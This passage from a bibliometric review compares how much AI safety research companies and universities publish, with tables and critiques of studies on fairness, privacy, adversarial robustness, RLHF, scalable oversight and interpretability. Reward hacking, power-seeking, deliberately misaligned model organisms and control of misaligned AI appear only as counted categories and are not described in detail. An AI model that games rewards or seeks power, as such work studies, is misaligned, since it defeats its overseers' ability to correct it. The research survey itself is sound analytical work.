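| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 55% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 28% |
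| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 94% |

The overall gap is small. To match the universities' rate, the companies would have needed about 26 more papers over the whole period, or roughly one per company each year. The shortfall comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. On accuracy, which covers errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the companies published at twice the universities' rate. On most of the other topics, the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

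The gap in medicine also may not reflect a difference in safety research. The search terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and only 26% of the medical papers found counted as safety research. Most of the rest were presumably about using AI in medicine. Several of the six universities have medical schools, so we would expect them to publish more such papers even if companies took the risks just as seriously. The evidence that companies neglect the subject is stronger for misinformation, where the universities' rate was almost three times the companies' and a larger share of the papers counted as safety research.

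The keywords are also a poor guide to whether researchers studied AI in real use. "Reward hacking" is on the list for influence on behaviour, but it often refers to a problem developers study during training. A paper on spotting misinformation could rely entirely on laboratory tests. But the copyright list includes "copyright violations" and not "copyright infringement", and the medical list omits "patient". The search could therefore overcount some topics and undercount others.

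In a different check, the researchers used two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, to identify which testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with AI after its release. Only about 15–35% did, and the share was apparently similar for companies and universities. This evidence is weak because both models left many papers unclassified, but it doesn't suggest that companies were unusually focused on laboratory testing.

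Citations don't suggest a large difference in attention either. The companies' nine medical papers received 1,239 citations, compared with 880 for the universities' 53. The two sectors' finance papers were cited almost equally often. Across all eight topics, the companies had about 5,300 citations and the universities about 5,000. These were again roughly 4% of the companies' total citations and 6% of the universities'.

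The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study for general readers, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), makes the companies' record look much worse. According to the summary, 96% of the companies' "safety" research stops at concerns that arise before a product's release. But the 96% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. It includes, for example, papers on making a language model run faster.

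We can make a rough estimate of the share that the summary should have given. If the percentages in the last column of the table apply equally to both sectors, about 32 of the companies' papers on these topics were safety papers, as were about 82 of the universities'. Dividing by each sector's safety papers gives:

Companies: 32 / 255 ≈ 12%

Universities: 82 / 438 ≈ 19%

These estimates may be slightly high because some papers could match more than one topic. They still suggest a real difference between the sectors, but the companies' share is about three times the 4% in the summary, and would be higher if we included research on deployed AI that the keywords missed.

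There is better evidence that both sectors published little on some of these risks. The search found only about five papers on copyright, counting fractional credits from both sectors, when AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. It found none on how chatbots might cause addiction or lead users to form relationships with them, and only four on moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful material. Two of those four were about moderating ads on Google's own platform, so companies had published some research on their working systems.

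The study doesn't measure companies' unpublished work. A company could monitor millions of conversations for signs of manipulation and never write a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to user feedback, and they mainly recommend giving outside researchers access to companies' records of how people use AI. The shortage of papers supports that recommendation because outsiders can't check unpublished work, but it is much weaker evidence that companies ignore these risks.

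### Do eleven institutions represent both sectors?

The study covers some of the most prominent institutions in AI, not a representative sample of companies and universities. All six universities are American, so it leaves out Tsinghua, which has more safety articles in the Research Almanac than any of the six except Carnegie Mellon. It also omits IBM and Amazon, which rank third and fourth among companies in the Almanac and could have different priorities from the five companies studied. Smaller universities may have fewer resources for research on large models than Stanford or MIT.

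Strauss and colleagues combine Google and DeepMind, which together account for 63% of the five companies' generative AI papers under fractional counting. Anthropic and OpenAI account for only 8% of the papers but receive 22% of the citations. Paper counts therefore mostly reflect Google's choice of subjects, while citation counts give much more weight to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This could explain why privacy and security research stands out in paper counts, whereas alignment and testing stand out in citation counts.

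Strauss and colleagues write that the differences in emphasis broadly confirm earlier findings, including Toner and Acharya's, but Toner and Acharya didn't compare universities with companies.

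## Do universities do more of the work on fairness, privacy and robustness?

Strauss and colleagues compared only eleven institutions. Larger datasets show that universities publish more than companies on fairness, privacy, and attacks against AI systems, which are one part of robustness. This could be just because universities publish more research overall. Fairness is the only one of the three subjects with good evidence that universities also devote a larger share of their own output to it, and that evidence covers only language model research up to 2023.

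### How much responsible AI research do companies publish?

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, compared 1,771 companies with 100 universities. They revised the paper in January 2026, but their publication data end in 2022. By "responsible AI" they mean research on the ethical and social implications of AI, which includes fairness and privacy. They used five datasets:

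| Dataset | Size | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers on all subjects | 679,919 by companies, 5,265,419 by universities | 2010–2022 |
| Conference papers | 106,012 from ten general AI conferences, 851 from three responsible AI conferences | 2010–2022 (general), 2018–2022 (responsible AI) |
| Responsible AI papers found by keyword | 36,022 | 2010–2022 |
| Citations of papers in US patents | 32.7 million | 1947–2022 |
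| AI patents | 141,770 | 1985–2018 |

A company qualified if it held at least one US patent on AI. This rule includes many companies outside the AI industry but could exclude young AI companies that had no patents yet.

To find the responsible AI papers, the researchers trained two classifiers on 7,355 examples, including 930 responsible AI papers from the three specialist conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). One classifier used a paper's abstract, and the other used its title and the name of the journal or conference. They then combined the results:

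score = 0.7 × abstract score + 0.3 × title and venue score

A paper counted as responsible AI if its score was above 0.5. This method could undercount companies' responsible AI papers, because a fairness paper at FAccT gets a higher score than a similar paper at a general machine learning conference, where companies have a larger presence. However, the overall pattern was the same in a search for more than 170 keywords that eight experts had helped to choose, and in a classification of the papers by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

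The researchers also checked 500 classified papers by hand and found that 92.4% of the classifications were correct. This is weaker evidence of the classifier's quality than it may seem, because responsible AI papers are so rare. A random sample of 500 from the whole collection would contain only about one on average, so a classifier that rejected every paper would be right more than 99% of the time.

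Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one responsible AI paper in the 13 years. The researchers compared the 100 companies with the most papers on conventional AI (AI research that isn't about responsible AI) with the 100 universities. On average, these companies published less responsible AI research than universities with a similar amount of AI research. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates close to those of elite universities. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers weighted each paper by its citations per year.

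Conference papers show a similar difference. From 2018 to 2022, 20–23% of each year's papers at the responsible AI conferences had a company author, compared with 29–37% at the general ones. Of the responsible AI conference papers, 94% had a university author. But companies contributed to half of the 50 most-cited papers from these conferences, although only six of the 50 came from companies alone.

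Ahmed and colleagues also point out that only 33 companies took part in FAccT, while more than 250 took part in each general conference. This is weaker evidence, because FAccT published 383 papers in those years and the general conferences averaged more than 6,000.

The researchers also used patents to test whether companies build on this work. US patents cited 396 responsible AI papers by universities and 88 by companies, so companies seem to draw more on university work than on industry work. The same patents cited 15,236 university papers on conventional AI, and the researchers conclude that patents rarely cite responsible AI research.

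However, there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. Patents cited about 3% of university papers in the data. For responsible AI, the figure is between 1% and 4%, depending on whether the count includes papers found by keyword. Patents may therefore be no less likely to cite university research on responsible AI than other university research. Companies can also use such research without patenting anything. IBM, for example, released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness.

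### Fairness

Within responsible AI, companies seem to focus on fairness at least as much as universities do. Ahmed and colleagues examined 10,408 abstracts written only by university researchers and 391 written only by company researchers. They used an algorithm to group the abstracts into ten themes by vocabulary. Company papers were concentrated in bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI and human–AI interaction. University papers were also concentrated in bias, along with "equitable AI", human-centric AI, and ethical and moral concerns. A second method, which allows a paper to belong partly to several topics, also associated algorithmic fairness with companies.

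This result depends on what we count as fairness. If we include "equitable AI", the companies' lead may disappear. In a separate analysis of papers from the three responsible AI conferences, companies used phrases such as "fairness metrics" and "implicit bias" less often than universities.

Universities almost certainly published more fairness papers in total. Even if all 391 company papers were about fairness, universities would need to devote only 4% of their responsible AI papers to the subject to overtake them. (This leaves out papers by authors from both sectors.)

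Fairness as a share of each sector's AI research is harder to determine:

fairness share of AI research = responsible AI share of AI research × fairness share of responsible AI research

Responsible AI makes up a smaller share of AI research at companies than at universities, but fairness may make up a larger share of companies' responsible AI research. Suppose responsible AI makes up 2.5% of universities' AI research and fairness makes up 20% of that. Fairness would then be 0.5% of their AI research. If the figures for companies were 1.5% and 30%, fairness would be 0.45% of their AI research, and a small increase in either figure could put companies ahead.

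Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) compared the shares directly in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, though only for language models. They collected 16,979 arXiv papers posted between January 2018 and September 2023 with terms such as "language model", "BERT" or "ChatGPT" in the title or abstract.

To sort the papers by topic, the researchers used a model that turned each abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for abstracts of similar meaning. They reduced these to two numbers per paper, plotted each paper as a point on a map, and grouped nearby points into 40 clusters. GPT-4 suggested a name for each cluster, and the researchers checked the names against samples of 25 papers. The number of clusters mattered for fairness because, with only 30, research on stereotypes in language models fell into the same cluster as research on detecting hate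 speech.

The researchers identified authors' institutions from the email addresses in their papers. They labelled by hand every institution with at least ten papers, which gave 280 universities and 41 companies. About a third of the papers had no author at any of these institutions, or no usable email address, so the results mostly describe institutions that publish many papers.

For each topic, the researchers compared its share of company-only papers with its share of university-only papers. These were the five topics that each sector favoured most strongly:

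| Favoured by universities | Favoured by companies |
|---|---|
| Legal and scientific documents | Speech recognition |
| Social media and misinformation | Efficiency and performance |
| Applications and benchmark tests | Knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) |
| Toxicity and hate speech | Search and retrieval |
| Biases and harms | Model architectures |

Universities therefore devoted a larger share of their language model research to bias. They also published more papers on it, since they had more than four times as many single-sector papers as companies. This is consistent with the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, who compared topics only within responsible AI. A company could publish little on responsible AI and still devote most of that work to fairness.

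Papers written jointly by universities and companies resembled company research more than university research. More than half of the company papers had a university co-author, and these joint papers rarely dealt with bias. Movva and colleagues compared the groups' topics using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups favour topics in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Joint papers had a correlation of 0.66 with company-only papers and −0.87 with university-only papers.

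The negative figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured each group against the average for all papers, most of which came from universities alone. If university-only papers are above average on a topic, the remaining papers must be below average. But joint papers don't have to resemble company-only papers for this to be true, so the figure of 0.66 is better evidence that joint papers follow companies' interests. The figure also means studies that credit joint papers fully to universities will understate universities' interest in bias when they work alone.

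An older study by Hagendorff and Meding found no such difference. They searched 10,000 papers from three leading AI conferences between 2015 and 2019, and words related to social impact were about as common in company papers as in university papers, according to *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023). But all three were technical conferences, where even university authors may have had little reason to discuss social impact.

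### Privacy

The evidence that universities favour privacy is weaker. Both main topic analyses by Ahmed and colleagues found that companies and universities alike were interested in privacy.

Ahmed and colleagues probably missed much of the technical research on privacy, however. Their list of keywords for conventional AI includes two important privacy techniques. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a model or statistic reveals very little about any one person. Federated learning lets phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their raw data. The keywords for responsible AI do include "privacy preserving", but the main classifier learned from conferences that focus on ethics, so it may have overlooked papers that are mostly about algorithms.

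Studies that count work on federated learning or differential privacy as conventional AI will underestimate how much privacy research companies do. The error could affect companies in particular, because Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 and helped develop ways to train neural networks with differential privacy.

The Research Almanac has one page on AI and information privacy and another on adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The table compares the leading companies on these pages with those on the safety page. Where a company isn't in a page's top ten, the table gives the highest count it could have. Google's row again has no name.

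| | Privacy articles | Adversarial machine learning articles | Safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23 | 140 | 326 |
| IBM | 20 | 120 | 241 |
| Tencent | 19 | 128 | 162 |
| State Grid (Chinese electricity company) | 15 | 36 | 76 or fewer |
| Google | 13 | 109 | 363 |
| Alibaba | 12 | 125 | 125 |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 10 | 32 or fewer | 76 or fewer |
| Amazon | 9 | 50 | 194 |
| Meta | 8 | 32 or fewer | 124 |
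| China Mobile | 8 | 32 or fewer | 76 or fewer |
| Baidu | 8 or fewer | 52 | 76 |
| Huawei | 8 or fewer | 44 | 76 or fewer |
| Nvidia | 8 or fewer | 32 | 83 |
| Robert Bosch | 8 or fewer | 32 or fewer | 93 |
| Total for each page's top ten companies | 137 | 836 | 1,787 |
| Leading university | 102 (Xidian) | 384 (Tsinghua) | 646 (Carnegie Mellon) |

Universities have a large lead in privacy research, according to figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Xidian University in China published more than four times as many privacy articles as Microsoft, the leading company. The gap is smaller on the Observatory's safety page, where the leading university published less than twice as many articles as the leading company.

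The page doesn't give totals for each sector, but we can estimate how much companies could have contributed. China's 1,781 articles were 23% of the total, which implies about 7,700 articles, and the American and Indian figures imply slightly fewer. If the total is 7,500, the ten leading companies account for less than 2%. No other company has more than eight articles, so it would take at least 217 more companies to bring companies' share to a quarter. Many articles may have no recorded affiliation, but even counting those, companies are unlikely to have published more than universities.

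University articles were also cited more here, unlike on the safety page. The nine universities among the ten leading organisations averaged 56 citations per article, compared with 44 for the ten companies.

Google's 13 articles in six years still seem few for a company so prominent in the field. The way articles qualify for the page may partly explain this. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, an article usually counts towards a subject if that subject is among the three that fit it best. A paper on federated learning might fit machine learning and distributed computing better than information privacy. The page could also include research that uses AI to protect privacy in other systems, which is different from preventing AI itself from exposing personal data.

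Universities don't clearly devote a larger share of their output to privacy than companies do. As a rough test, we can divide each organisation's privacy articles by its safety articles, which gives about 9% for Tsinghua, 8% for IBM, 7% for Microsoft and 4% for Google. Carnegie Mellon isn't among the ten leading organisations on the privacy page, so it can have at most 52 privacy articles, or 8% of its safety articles. Google's figure is lower than the other two companies', but it may be an undercount.

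### Robustness

The two large studies provide little evidence about robustness. Ahmed and colleagues count "robust AI" as a keyword for responsible AI, but "adversarial examples" and "adversarial training" as keywords for conventional AI. Movva and colleagues put attacks on language models and privacy in a single cluster of 528 papers, which wasn't among the five topics that either sector favoured most strongly. A strong preference for robustness in one sector could be hidden in this cluster if the other sector preferred privacy.

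The Almanac's page on adversarial machine learning is more useful, at least for robustness to hostile inputs. Universities again published more. Tsinghua had almost three times as many articles as Microsoft, and nine universities had 2,515 article credits, compared with 836 for the ten leading companies. The companies' articles received more citations on average, 76 against 43. Geography may explain some of this difference, because eight of the nine universities are Chinese and the other is in Singapore, and Chinese articles on the subject average 26 citations, compared with 43 for American ones.

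Differences between countries also seem to matter more than those between sectors in how much organisations emphasise the subject. Dividing adversarial machine learning articles by safety articles gives the following ratios:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alibaba 1.0, Tencent 0.8, Baidu 0.7 | IBM 0.5, Microsoft 0.4, Google 0.3, Amazon 0.3 |
| Universities | Zhejiang at least 1.0, Tsinghua 0.7 | Carnegie Mellon at most 0.3, Stanford at most 0.5 |

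These ratios aren't true percentages, since an article can appear on one page but not the other. But they suggest that Alibaba and Tencent are more like Chinese universities than like Google or Amazon in this respect. Comparing American universities with Chinese companies could therefore give the opposite result from comparing Chinese universities with American companies.

The page from the Emerging Technology Observatory may also include a lot of research on other subjects. It covers about 33,500 articles, 60% as many as the safety page, even though hostile inputs are only one of many subjects in ETO's definition of safety. Some of the articles may be about generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two models against each other and have little to do with robustness, despite the name. Including them could inflate the figures for Nvidia, which has done prominent work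 on image generation and averages 239 citations per article on this page, far more than any other company in the top ten.

The study by Hagendorff and Meding has the same problem. They found that university papers were about two years behind company papers in using fashionable terms, including "adversarial". Many of the papers that used that word could have been about generating images, so the lag doesn't necessarily mean that companies took up robustness earlier.

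Eight of the ten leading companies on the adversarial machine learning page sell cloud computing: Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, IBM, Google, Baidu, Amazon and Huawei. Together they account for 92% of the top ten's article credits. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep security research private or publish it only on their own websites, so some of these companies' research may be missing from the data.

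No carmakers are in the top ten, but this doesn't mean they neglect robustness. A car has to recognise a pedestrian in fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, and neither problem involves an attacker. Research on such problems belongs on the Almanac's safety page, where Robert Bosch, a major supplier of car parts, is one of the ten leading companies. Some of it may also appear on the autonomy page, where the Emerging Technology Observatory lists Bosch, BMW and Honda among the leading corporate publishers.

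Neither page separates research on robustness to noise and unfamiliar conditions from other work on safety or self-driving vehicles, so we can't tell from the Almanac whether companies or universities publish more of it. If carmakers and their suppliers do most of their robustness research on these problems, a comparison based only on research on hostile attacks will underestimate the companies' contribution.

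## Do companies do more of the work on interpretability, RLHF and scalable oversight?

The common claim that companies do more of this work is only partly true. Researchers at companies did much to start RLHF and scalable oversight, and OpenAI's best-known RLHF paper is one of the most cited in the field. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contribute to a minority of the interpretability papers at the main machine learning conferences. They also lead a minority of the papers on alignment training, which includes RLHF. For scalable oversight, the available counts don't show which sector publishes more.

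### Where did the three subjects begin?

RLHF in its current form comes from companies. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which behaviour was better. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training, replacing a hand-written formula for what the robot or program should achieve.

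Universities also contributed to this. Academic researchers had already trained simpler systems on people's ratings. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions up to June 2026, traces RLHF back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda whose authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley began studying the related question of how machines can learn what people value.

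OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions made RLHF important for language models. People preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, released later that year.

Scalable oversight also came mainly from companies. The 2016 agenda named it as a problem, and researchers then proposed several solutions. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, lists the origins of three of them:

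| Proposal | How it works | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a person judges | OpenAI |
| Recursive reward modelling | People train AI assistants, which then help them judge a more capable system | DeepMind |
| Factored cognition | People break a hard question into pieces small enough to answer separately | Ought, a nonprofit |

In an early experiment that Anthropic ran in 2022, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

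Company support for scalable oversight has been unsteady. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, scalable oversight lost its main institutional backer as a result. Other companies continued to work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a team at Google DeepMind for "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight.

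Interpretability is older, and much of its early work took place in universities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to work such as Geoffrey Hinton's at Carnegie Mellon in 1986, which showed that the units of a small network could learn to represent recognisable features of concepts.

When deep learning became practical in the 2010s, university researchers began to look inside larger networks. A Stanford group found units in a text-predicting network that kept track of quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Other researchers used "probing", in which they trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to see whether it contained certain information, such as the length of a sentence. (A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.)

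Universities also developed much of explainable AI. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, came from the University of Washington. They estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision, such as refusing a loan.

Companies played a larger part in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. It grew partly out of articles in the online journal *Distill*, where Chris Olah and colleagues argued that neural networks consist of meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah, the best-known author of this research, worked on it at Google, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic.

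Even company research on interpretability builds on academic work. In 2024, an Anthropic team used a sparse autoencoder to separate a language model's internal activity into features that people could name, including unsafe code, bias and deception. The team could change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research on sparse coding, including university studies of vision in the 1990s.

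### Which of these subjects do the leading companies publish on?

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They did the study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They included only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse.

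The researchers looked for papers on the companies' websites and on arXiv. An arXiv paper qualified only if its title contained one of their safety terms and its first author listed one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the approach that fit it best:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
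| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that might be safer) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) | 1 |

They also looked for papers on the safety of interacting AI systems and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, but found none that fit best in either category.

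The first two approaches account for 63% of the papers, which fits the common claim. However, "enhancing human feedback" includes both RLHF and scalable oversight. A paper on making a chatbot more polite with RLHF could fall in the same category as one on debate between AI systems more capable than their judge, so we can't tell how many of the 31 papers belong to each subject.

Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues credit the company with 12 of 17, although they give the total elsewhere as 19. Its share is about two-thirds with either total. The 17 may be left over from the study's first version, which lacked some papers because of an error in the code. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* webpage still gives the study's old total of 61 papers.

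That proportion may be too high. In an online discussion of the study, a knowledgeable commenter objected that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. The researchers replied that most of the missing papers were not linked on the company's website and had none of the search terms in their titles. They declined to add the papers afterwards because this would have treated the companies inconsistently.

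If Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, Google DeepMind wrote at most seven. If those seven were only half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, the true total would be 26. Interpretability would still rank below human feedback, but Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers would fall from 63% to 46%.

The same commenter thought the researchers had defined human feedback too broadly, so that it covered almost any paper on "aligning" a model after its initial training. The study also drew a complaint for counting Anthropic's short "Circuits Updates", which Anthropic's website calls papers, but not comparable blog posts by Google DeepMind. The researchers said they had let each company decide what counts as a paper.

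Even with these corrections, we couldn't tell whether companies lead, because the study has no university papers to compare with. Even if 39% of the companies' papers are about human feedback, the figure for universities could be 20% or 50%. The study also can't show that companies prefer interpretability to fairness or privacy, because its definition of safety leaves out most fairness and privacy research. For example, it excludes company research on making models forget personal data, since this has little to do with large-scale risks.

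A later count has the same limitations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists 127 papers relevant to extreme risks that companies published between January 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none. The index doesn't sort the papers by subject.

The index may also undercount company research. It extends a collection that began as *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, whose compiler mostly ignored papers that companies wrote with outside researchers.

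Either way, the companies' papers appear to be a small part of the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out those on safety. The author believes, without having counted, that academics wrote the vast majority.

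### How many conference papers involve the companies?

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026, allows a better estimate. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as frontier safety. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subjects, the largest of which were:

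| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |

The tracker's subjects don't quite match the three in this section's title. It puts explainable AI in a separate class outside safety, so its interpretability figure leaves out research in which universities have been prominent. Alignment training includes RLHF and other ways to train a model to behave as intended, but a paper that uses RLHF only to improve a model's performance would probably count as general AI research.

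The tracker's creators also searched the full texts for selected safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They credited organisations in two ways. In the first, they credited each paper to the one organisation that appeared to have led the work, and a company qualified only if its own authors led the paper. In the second, they credited each paper to every organisation listed as an affiliation.

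| | Papers led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 42 or fewer | 74 |
| Anthropic | 42 or fewer | 51 |

Google DeepMind had a supporting role in 65 of its 107 papers, which is common when companies work with universities. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports that university researchers were first authors on about 80% of joint papers at leading AI conferences in most years after 2012. We should count all 107 papers to see where the company contributes, but the 42 it led are better for judging who directs the research.

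Only MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers (48), and Mila, an academic research institute in Quebec (46), led more papers than Google DeepMind. However, the tracker's criteria for crediting papers were more lenient for organisations other than companies, so these small differences don't mean much.

About 600 of the safety papers have a verified link to an organisation or funder on the list. For 2026, the figure is 150 of 954, or 16%. The list covers organisations known for safety work, so the unlinked papers could include some from a bank's research department as well as from universities. Some links are to organisations that aren't companies, such as Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers.

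### What is the most that the three companies could have contributed?

The tracker's main results give totals by subject and totals by organisation, but not the two together. We can still work out upper limits. The three companies appear on at most 107 + 74 + 51 = 232 papers, or 10% of the safety papers. The true number is lower if they wrote any papers together. They led at most 3 × 42 = 126. For each subject, we can then ask what the companies' share would be if all of these papers were about that subject:

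highest possible share = companies' safety papers / all papers on the subject

| Subject | Highest possible share with a company author | Highest possible share led by the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 35% | 19% |
| Alignment training | 51% | 28% |
| Scalable oversight | 100% | 77% |

The actual shares must be much lower for at least some subjects, since the same paper can't count towards all three subjects. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which could raise the limit for interpretability from 35% to 39%. The three companies would still be absent from most interpretability papers.

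The limits don't include other companies, such as Microsoft or Alibaba. Including them could raise the companies' share a good deal, but probably not to a majority. Ahmed and colleagues found company authors on only about a third of the papers at general AI conferences.

Interpretability made up 24% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found from the three companies, and would make up about 30% if we added seven missing papers from Google DeepMind. In the tracker, it makes up 28% of all safety papers. By this measure, companies don't favour interpretability much more than other safety researchers do.

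The difference is larger for human feedback, which accounts for 39% of the companies' papers, while alignment training and scalable oversight together account for 27% of the tracker's. This is consistent with the claim that companies specialise in these subjects. The comparison is rough, though, because the categories differ and most of the tracker's papers date from 2025 and 2026, after Delaney and colleagues had finished their search.

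### Who leads on each subject?

Whether companies do more of the work on **interpretability** depends on the branch. Universities did much of the early work, while companies were central to the rise of mechanistic interpretability. Neither sector clearly leads in citations among the eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues compared.

Companies now publish less than half of interpretability papers, even on mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025. For the same year, the Future of Life Institute lists 41 company papers on all safety subjects. Even if all 41 were about mechanistic interpretability and appeared at those venues, they would make up less than half of the 100. Joint papers missing from the institute's list could narrow the gap, but those would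 be partly university work.

The evidence that companies do more of the work is stronger for **RLHF**. They developed the modern method and probably also lead in citations, since OpenAI's 2022 paper is popular and companies lead in citations in alignment research.

However, RLHF has become a standard technique, and researchers in many places now publish on it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports 1,777 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2025. The Future of Life Institute counted 38 papers on extreme risks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that year, but its count excludes research that uses RLHF mainly to make models more capable. These three companies are therefore unlikely to publish most RLHF research, but we can't say how much comes from universities and how much from other companies without affiliations for the 1,777 papers.

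**Scalable oversight** also began mostly in companies, but it has no separate citation figures, and the limits calculated above are too loose to show who publishes most. The tracker's creators have published their data, and there are only 164 papers on the subject, so one person could find out by looking up every author's affiliations.

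## How have the shares of each subject moved since 2020?

Since 2020, frontier safety has grown much faster than AI ethics at the main AI conferences. Fairness and privacy research kept growing, but its share of the two fields combined roughly halved. Within frontier safety, interpretability's share fell as the share of research on attacking, testing and constraining language models rose. These figures combine authors from all sectors, and there is much less evidence on companies alone.

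### The field before 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) provide a baseline in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They wrote search queries for eleven subjects and counted the matching papers from 1985 to 2019 in three databases. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

The researchers plotted their counts by subject without printing the numbers, but they describe how quickly each subject was growing:

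| Subject | Growth up to 2019 | What the search required |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The field's largest source of growth | "Explainable", "interpretable" or "interpretability", plus an AI term |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | Strong | "Adversarial examples" |
| Value alignment | Strong, from a low level | "Value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Fairness | Slight | "Bias", "fairness" or "discrimination", plus "AI" or "algorithmic", plus "ethics" |
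| Privacy | Slight | "Privacy", plus "AI" or "artificial intelligence" |

RLHF and scalable oversight had no searches of their own. Some papers on them may have counted as value alignment, but only if they also mentioned ethics.

The fairness search also required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on equalising a lender's error rates between groups might never use, so the slight growth in fairness may partly reflect a narrow search. The privacy search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, while the others covered every database field. This difference would have lowered the privacy count relative to the rest.

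Interpretability also meant something different then. Of all the papers found, 1,017 had "decision trees" as a keyword and 929 had "fuzzy systems". Both are older techniques whose rules people can often read directly, so many of the interpretability papers were probably about building models simple enough to understand. Much of the later research tries to explain models too complex to understand directly. The study doesn't separate companies from universities, so it can't show which sector accounted for the growth.

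### Frontier safety overtakes ethics

The most detailed yearly figures come from Silva, who, with Serena Oduro, wrote the study of 69,290 conference papers. The study covers four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO), but leaves out workshops and separate dataset tracks.

The study has four classes: AI ethics, frontier safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. After both passes of the sorting, 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers remained. The safety papers were very unevenly spread over the six years:

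| | Accepted papers | Frontier safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
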